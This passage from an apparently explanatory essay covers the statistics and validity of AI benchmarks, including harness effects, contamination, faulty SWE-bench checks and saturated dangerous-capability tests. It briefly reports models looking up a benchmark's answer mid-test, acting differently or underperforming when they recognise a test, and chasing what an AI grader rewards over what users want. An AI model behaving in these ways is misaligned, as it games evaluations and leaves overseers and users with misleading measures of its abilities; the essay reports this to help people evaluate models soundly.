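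$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the real variation between models and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is how much judges differ in which models they favour. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, this limit was 0.798 with current judge models, just below the conventional target of 0.8. Only more judges or a different scoring method could raise it. When judges chose between two answers instead of rating them singly, the limit rose to 0.986, but models won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

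Ordinary error bars leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of prompts. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this made them 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the correct error bars were about two to three times as large.

### Why 1,000 questions about 20 people are not 1,000 observations

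Suppose a test asks 50 questions about each of 20 people. If a model mistakes one person's sister for their wife, it may get a dozen questions about that family wrong. Those errors all come from one mistake, but a simple formula counts them as twelve separate pieces of evidence.

If each person has $m$ questions and results for the same person correlate at $r$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

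independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the table shows how much more is gained by adding people than by adding questions.

| People | Questions per person | Total questions | Worth, in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 714 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For a model that scores 65% on the first of these tests, the standard error is 3.7 points, although the simple formula gives 1.5. Adding more questions about the same 20 people could never make the score more precise than 200 independent questions would. DynamicMem's 3,634 problems about ten people would give less precision than 100 independent questions.

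The same applies to questions that share a document. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation within each group from the results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was 3.05 times the simple standard error. When Kotawala grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into their 14 subjects, the number of neighbouring pairs of models in the top ten that the test couldn't separate rose from four to six out of nine.

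A tester comparing two models should apply the clustering to the differences between their results. The effect of one person's messy records cancels out if they confuse both models equally, but not if they confuse only one.

### Getting more information from each task

Partial credit can make a small test more precise. Suppose graders record the share of criteria each answer meets, and these scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, compared with about 48 for pass-or-fail results. Detecting a five-point gap without pairing then takes about 390 tasks instead of 1,470. This assumes the gap is still five points under the new scoring. Testers need to check that, because partial credit can shrink or even reverse the gap.

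Choosing better tasks helps too. Anand had a separate judge score candidate questions and kept the ones where models' scores varied most. With 30 questions and one judge from a wider panel, reliability was 0.70 for the selected questions and 0.46 for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard, another set of chat prompts, reached 0.74 without this screening.

Questions that separate a strong model from a weak one may not separate two strong ones. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, differences between models accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets. Testers should therefore screen questions with models about as capable as the ones they will rank, but not with those same models.

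### The luck of the leader

Ranking models by score favours those that scored well partly by luck. If ten models are equally good, the top scorer is the one that happened to suit the test's tasks best.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck inflates the top score by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ranking all 173 entries on each set. Two entries had originally tied for first place with 79.2%, and correcting for luck lowers their score to 78.3%. Each came first in only about 30% of the new rankings, and 13 entries belong in the leading group. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Some of those seven may still be real, because luck had probably inflated the previous record too.

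The problem also occurs below the top ranks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found no statistical support for the order in 391 of them.

### When the setup changes the order

A gap between two models' scores can be far too large to be chance and still come from the test setup. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Adding a search assistant to otherwise identical software reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

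Many reports of harness effects rest on single runs, so part of the difference may be noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses and reran them with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the test. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every harness.

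Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, the open-source harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue answers cut off at the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The table shows two cases in which the harness changed how two models compared.

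| Models and test | One setup (%) | Another setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym harness: 34.4 and 34.9 | nano-agent harness: 31.4 and 63.5 |
| HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks | mini-SWE-agent: 55.6 and 45.6 | OpenCode: 50.0 and 60.0 |

The figures in the first row come from Bjarnason and colleagues, and each is based on ten runs. The second row averages two runs reported by Liu and Han, and it is much less certain because it covers only 45 tasks.

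Some models are less sensitive to the harness. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order across three harness settings on long AI research tasks. The harness mainly affected how much each model's results varied between runs.

Reasoning effort can also reorder models, as it did with Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra on Humanity's First Exam. Memory and processing power affect scores too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources and scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks in new ways, such as installing large software packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory.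 Anthropic advises scepticism about score gaps below 3 points unless the test setups are documented and match.

Limits on time and steps can hide ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The score roughly doubled, a difference of only about one vulnerability.

A spending limit can favour whichever agent is cheaper to run. In a comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. For the price of one Claude Code run, a user could run pi 23 times and keep the best result.

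An open-weight model's score can depend on which company hosts it. The Decoder reported that in tests by Epoch AI, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others.

### The same setup for all, or the best for each?

Epoch AI uses much the same setup for every model on several of its tests, with identical prompts, no system prompt and each model's default temperature, according to its methodology. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat and suits a company that wants to swap models in its existing software. But the choice of setup can determine the result. Someone who tested DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2 only in R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, would call them equal and miss a 32-point gap in the other harness.

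The alternative is to give each model the setup in which it does best. This suits someone choosing between finished products, but it leaves developers a lot of freedom in how they run the tests. OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI also changed two harness settings for one test, added instructions about writing clean code for another and removed the time limit from a third. It disclosed all of this, and each change has a plausible reason. But a developer knows its own model best and has little incentive to tune the setup as carefully for a competitor's.

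Reporting only the highest score across several settings also rewards luck. If a tester tries five equally good effort settings and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing each model's setup on separate tasks, with the same tuning budget for every model, and running the real test once the choice is final.

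A developer's own harness isn't necessarily the best one for its model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared harnesses on three benchmarks. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of them, but it scored higher in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench. GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex.

Publishing results under both policies is the most informative option. If a model leads under both, its lead probably doesn't depend on the harness. If the order changes, readers should choose the result that matches how they plan to use the model.

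### What a results table must state

Papers often omit basic facts about their evaluations. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only about a fifth stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A table that supports a ranking should include at least the information in this invented example.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Version 2.1, with 600 tasks about 300 people |
| Models | Exact versions of A and B, both at high reasoning effort |
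| Setup | Same harness version and tools, 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory |
| Limits | Two hours and $5 per attempt |
| Scoring | Pass or fail, decided by a named judge model and checked by experts on 60 tasks |
| Runs | Three per task, averaged |
| Scores | A 65.0%, B 60.0% |
| Difference | 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 7.7, paired by task and clustered by person |
| Refusals, crashes and timeouts | A 1%, B 2%, counted as failures |

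The benchmark version matters because repairs can change scores a lot. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and agents' scores rose by up to 12 points while their ranking barely changed.

The interval for the difference between models A and B is the most important entry in the table, because separate error bars don't show how much pairing narrows that interval or clustering widens it. If the interval includes zero, the table should give both models the same rank. With many models, the intervals need to be wider to allow for the number of comparisons. Developers should publish the result of every run on every task so that readers can compare any two models themselves.

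## Whether the test measures what matters, and how long it lasts

One model can lead another by far more than chance would explain, for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is named after. Suppose a reading test asks for one-word answers and a program accepts only exact matches. A model that replies "Paris" passes and one that replies "The answer is Paris" fails, even if both understood the text equally well. Adding more questions would only make this misleading result more certain. A test can also separate models by the length of their answers, if the judge gives longer answers higher scores, or by how well they know a particular tool.

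A model's score can depend more on the setup than on the ability under test. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test, but 99.9% in a setup called a Provider Adapter. The scores alone don't show whether the adapter removed an unfair obstacle or gave the model real help.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

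Social scientists have long used two checks for this problem. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. Discrimination, the power to give models different scores, is a separate property. A reasoning test could give models widely different scores and still lack discriminant validity because it ranks them exactly as a vocabulary test does.

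Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 on safety topics such as bias and refusal. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers say it measures, then ran 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four on which the answer format had distorted the rankings.

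They calculated a rank correlation for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, but so did many with different labels. For example, a reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. Summarisation was the only exception. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly, and some pairs on bias or refusal ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

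Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they fitted item response curves once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well each version predicted held-back results, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities should predict better if the benchmarks measure different things. For pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, the improvement was only 0.011, smaller than the 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. It was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a large difference.

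How a benchmark's answers were scored often predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject label. When the researchers distinguished only between model judges and all other scoring, the label no longer helped predict agreement. Two rubric-graded tests may therefore agree partly because the same models score well with different judges.

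Some benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings of models correlated more strongly with rankings from the reasoning benchmarks than with those from the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model, so a gain in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

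The finding about reasoning and knowledge is harder to apply to frontier models. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores would agree closely among children aged six to sixteen, because both improve with age, but much less closely among sixteen-year-olds alone. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. They also left out tasks with several steps, so their results don't cover agents.

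### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If most capability tests rank models in a similar order, it makes sense to combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the curve from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope.

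No model has to take every test. Suppose an old model took tests X and Y, and a new one took Y and Z. Their scores on Y show how far apart the models are, which helps show how much harder Z is than X. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope together. It then sets the scale, which has no maximum, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, therefore separates models in that range much better. At today's frontier, WeirdML separates them better. By the same formula, a rise in capability from 164 to 166 adds about 2.3 points on WeirdML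 but only 0.7 on ARC-AGI, where both models would be close to the maximum score.

Small gaps on the index need caution. Epoch includes a model if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing, so a new model's score can rest on little evidence. Epoch also refits the whole scale as results arrive. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra, while Mantell and Stewart gave it 166 in October, a change as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, points out that the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. This favours models tested in more settings.

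METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can handle, provides some outside support for the scale. Epoch AI found that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. This agreement is a form of convergent validity, but it is weak evidence that the index measures usefulness at work, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that are easy to grade.

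### A near tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own work tasks. That gap could be due to chance, because Epoch had only 11 tasks. The earlier estimate of a 17-point margin of error assumed that the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. If the standard deviation were 15, the margin would be only about 10 points, and Fable's lead would clearly exceed it. The results for each task would show which standard deviation is closer to the real one.

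The models may also have different strengths that cancel out in a single number. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's maths index but 164 on its software index, and Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering even though it came first on their own work benchmark. Epoch's tasks include building data tools and designing graphics, which could suit Fable better. However, the previous versions of both models also had different strengths and tied at 65% on the work tasks in October, so a difference between maths and software isn't enough to explain the new gap.

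A third possibility is that training aimed at benchmarks raised one model's index score more than its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can easily raise scores on public benchmarks by building practice environments that closely mimic the tasks. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own selection of tests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value and poor at working out what the user wants. This commentator's impression fits the explanation but doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

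New private tests of the same abilities could distinguish between these explanations. GPT-6.2 Astra should keep its advantage on new maths problems if it really is stronger at maths, but the advantage should shrink if training on similar tasks inflated its scores. Testing the models on more work tasks would show whether the 17-point gap persists. Until then, the small sample is the simplest explanation for much of the gap. Someone choosing a model for work like Epoch's should still give the work tasks more weight than the index, because those tasks are much closer to the job.

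### How answers leak

A sound test can get worse without anyone changing it, because models can be exposed to its items or their answers in training or by search during the test. This exposure is called contamination. Developers train models on vast amounts of public text, which may include the questions, the answers or a discussion of both. A model can benefit from this exposure without memorising an answer word for word.

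Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes a model that suspected a search question was artificial, worked out which benchmark it came from and obtained the answer. Its score on that question is a poor measure of its ability to research the subject. Even if a model never looks for the answers, it may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, and its score then reflects its behaviour in tests rather than in ordinary use.

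### SWE-bench Verified

Automatic checks that reject correct work, like wrong answer keys, do the most harm when models score close to the maximum, because they may then account for most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model is given the description and the code, and its solution must pass a set of hidden automatic checks.

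By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

The most common fault was a check that required details the description never mentioned. In one case, the checks required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it used any other name. Other checks tested for features beyond those described. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed because they hadn't fixed the other two.

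The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best model had less than three points of real room to improve. The set may contain other faults, because OpenAI audited only the problems that were difficult for o3.

Models could pass some of the faulty problems if they remembered the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. In a separate test, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying to get task details from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details from the description for some tasks. This proves that the models had seen those tasks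 before, but not how many points each model gained as a result.

Faulty checks and leaked answers are worse together than separately. If a check requires a function name that the task doesn't give, a capable model that has never seen the solution fails because it doesn't guess the name, while a model that remembers it passes. Near the maximum score, differences between models then reflect memory more than programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

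That recommendation lasted less than five months, until 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, based on a review with AI agents that found 200 and a review by engineers that found 249. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. But some had checks so weak that incomplete work could pass, and models may have passed others by guessing or remembering details the tasks left out.

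OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it published examples from the Verified audit that outsiders can check, and its complaints apply to every developer's models. Faults are common in other benchmarks too. Mantell and Stewart reported that in Epoch's latest reviews of eight benchmarks, one passed, three were flawed and four had too little published information for a verdict.

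### What it costs to keep a test useful

Each of the main defences protects a test against some kinds of decay but makes it harder, in its own way, to compare old and new models.

| Defence | What it protects against | What it leaves | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Answers leaking into training | Questions becoming too easy | Small while the set stays the same, but outsiders can't check it |
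| Regular replacement | Leaks, and saturation if the new questions are harder | New faults in each batch | Large, because each version starts a new series |
| Generated variants | Memorised answers | Practice on the same type of task | Moderate, because variants differ in difficulty |
| Tasks with no known ceiling | Saturation | Leaked methods and faulty scoring | Small for raw results, but equal gains may not mean equal progress |

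Keeping a test private isn't enough to make it last, since models now score near the maximum on some private tests too. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the problems and checks as they could with SWE-bench Verified, and have to trust the test's owner. OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately and reviewers grade by hand, which costs much more than collecting problems from public code.

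When a new version of a test replaces the old one, scores before and after the change are hard to compare unless testers run some models on both. If a model scores 80% on the old version and 50% on the new one, a later model's 60% on the new version shows progress. If the earlier model had taken only the old version, that 60% would look like a decline. Developers withdraw old models, so testers have to run them on the new version while they still can. Testers can also link the versions by reusing some old questions, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

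Variants of a question are easy to generate when a program can change the names or numbers in it. They stop a model from repeating a remembered answer, but a developer can still train on thousands of similar questions. That may be harmless if the test is meant to measure exactly that skill, but it is more serious if the questions are meant to represent a much wider ability. Testers who give each model different variants also need enough of them for the differences in difficulty to average out.

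Tasks with no known ceiling, such as making a program run faster, can distinguish between models for longer. But the scores may be hard to interpret, because cutting a program's running time from 100 seconds to 50 may be easy, while cutting it from 50 to 45 may take a new idea. The results are comparable only if every model's program runs on the same hardware.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each, because they think it's a mistake to judge all models by one set. Within each era, they set the best result to 100. Changing the benchmarks keeps the tests relevant, but a score of 75 in one era can't be compared with a 75 in another. Gaps between models are also hard to compare across eras. The best open model they tested trailed by 35.8 points at the start of the first era and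 by 12.1 at the start of the second, and some of that change could come from the choice of tests.

Epoch's index keeps a continuous record by linking the benchmarks statistically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability estimated this way rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the calculation doesn't use release dates. The method assumes that one kind of ability connects grade-school maths to day-long programming jobs. That assumption is hard to avoid when tracking a long trend, but a recent test of the relevant work is better for choosing between two current models, even if it has no history.

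Whether to retire a test also depends on what could replace it. Cloutier and colleagues kept Humanity's Last Exam for the reasoning era, despite its many known problems, because they found no close substitute. They left out SWE-bench Pro, which they also consider flawed, because another benchmark measures much the same thing.

### When a full test can no longer rule out danger

Developers also use benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe to release. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is evidence that the model lacks it, if the testers helped the model do its best. A near-perfect score shows that the model can do almost everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. Once every new model scores that high, the test can no longer show that any of them lacks more dangerous abilities than the ones it covers.

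The kinds of decay also have different consequences here. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary caution. Checks that reject correct work make it look less capable, so a developer may release a model it should have held back. Test recognition can have the same effect if the model does worse on tests it recognizes.

METR ran into the problem of a saturated test in early 2026. Its time-horizon suite consists mostly of software tasks, and METR estimates how long skilled people need for them. It then fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Estimating it accurately requires plenty of tasks that the model fails.

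Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the suite, and frontier models could reliably do all but about a dozen of its tasks. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours. A model that can handle half of all 12-hour jobs poses a different risk from one that can handle half of all 60-hour jobs, and the suite couldn't distinguish between them.

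METR also reports the horizon for 80% success, which Kirgis prefers because a model that succeeds half the time will rarely finish several tasks in a row. That horizon is shorter, so more of the suite's tasks are near it, which should make it easier to measure. But it is less useful for ruling out danger, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

Adding longer tasks would restore some headroom, but it would be expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and that work alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also master the tasks before the suite was ready, as they did with many of MirrorCode's early ones.

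METR has also looked beyond benchmarks. In 2025 it ran an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers and found no significant gain. That method later became less reliable too, and METR began considering surveys and observational data instead. These can cover real work that a fixed test suite leaves out, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them, and observational data can't easily separate the effect of AI from other influences on their work.

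Anthropic faced a similar problem with Opus 4.6, which reached the ceiling on tests meant to show that it couldn't do an AI researcher's job. The company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. They knew the work well, but outsiders have reason to be wary of a developer's survey of its own staff. Independent auditors would be easier to trust, if developers let them see enough of the same evidence. If a model does have the dangerous ability, even a better test can't rule it out, so the decision to release the model has to depend on the safeguards around it.
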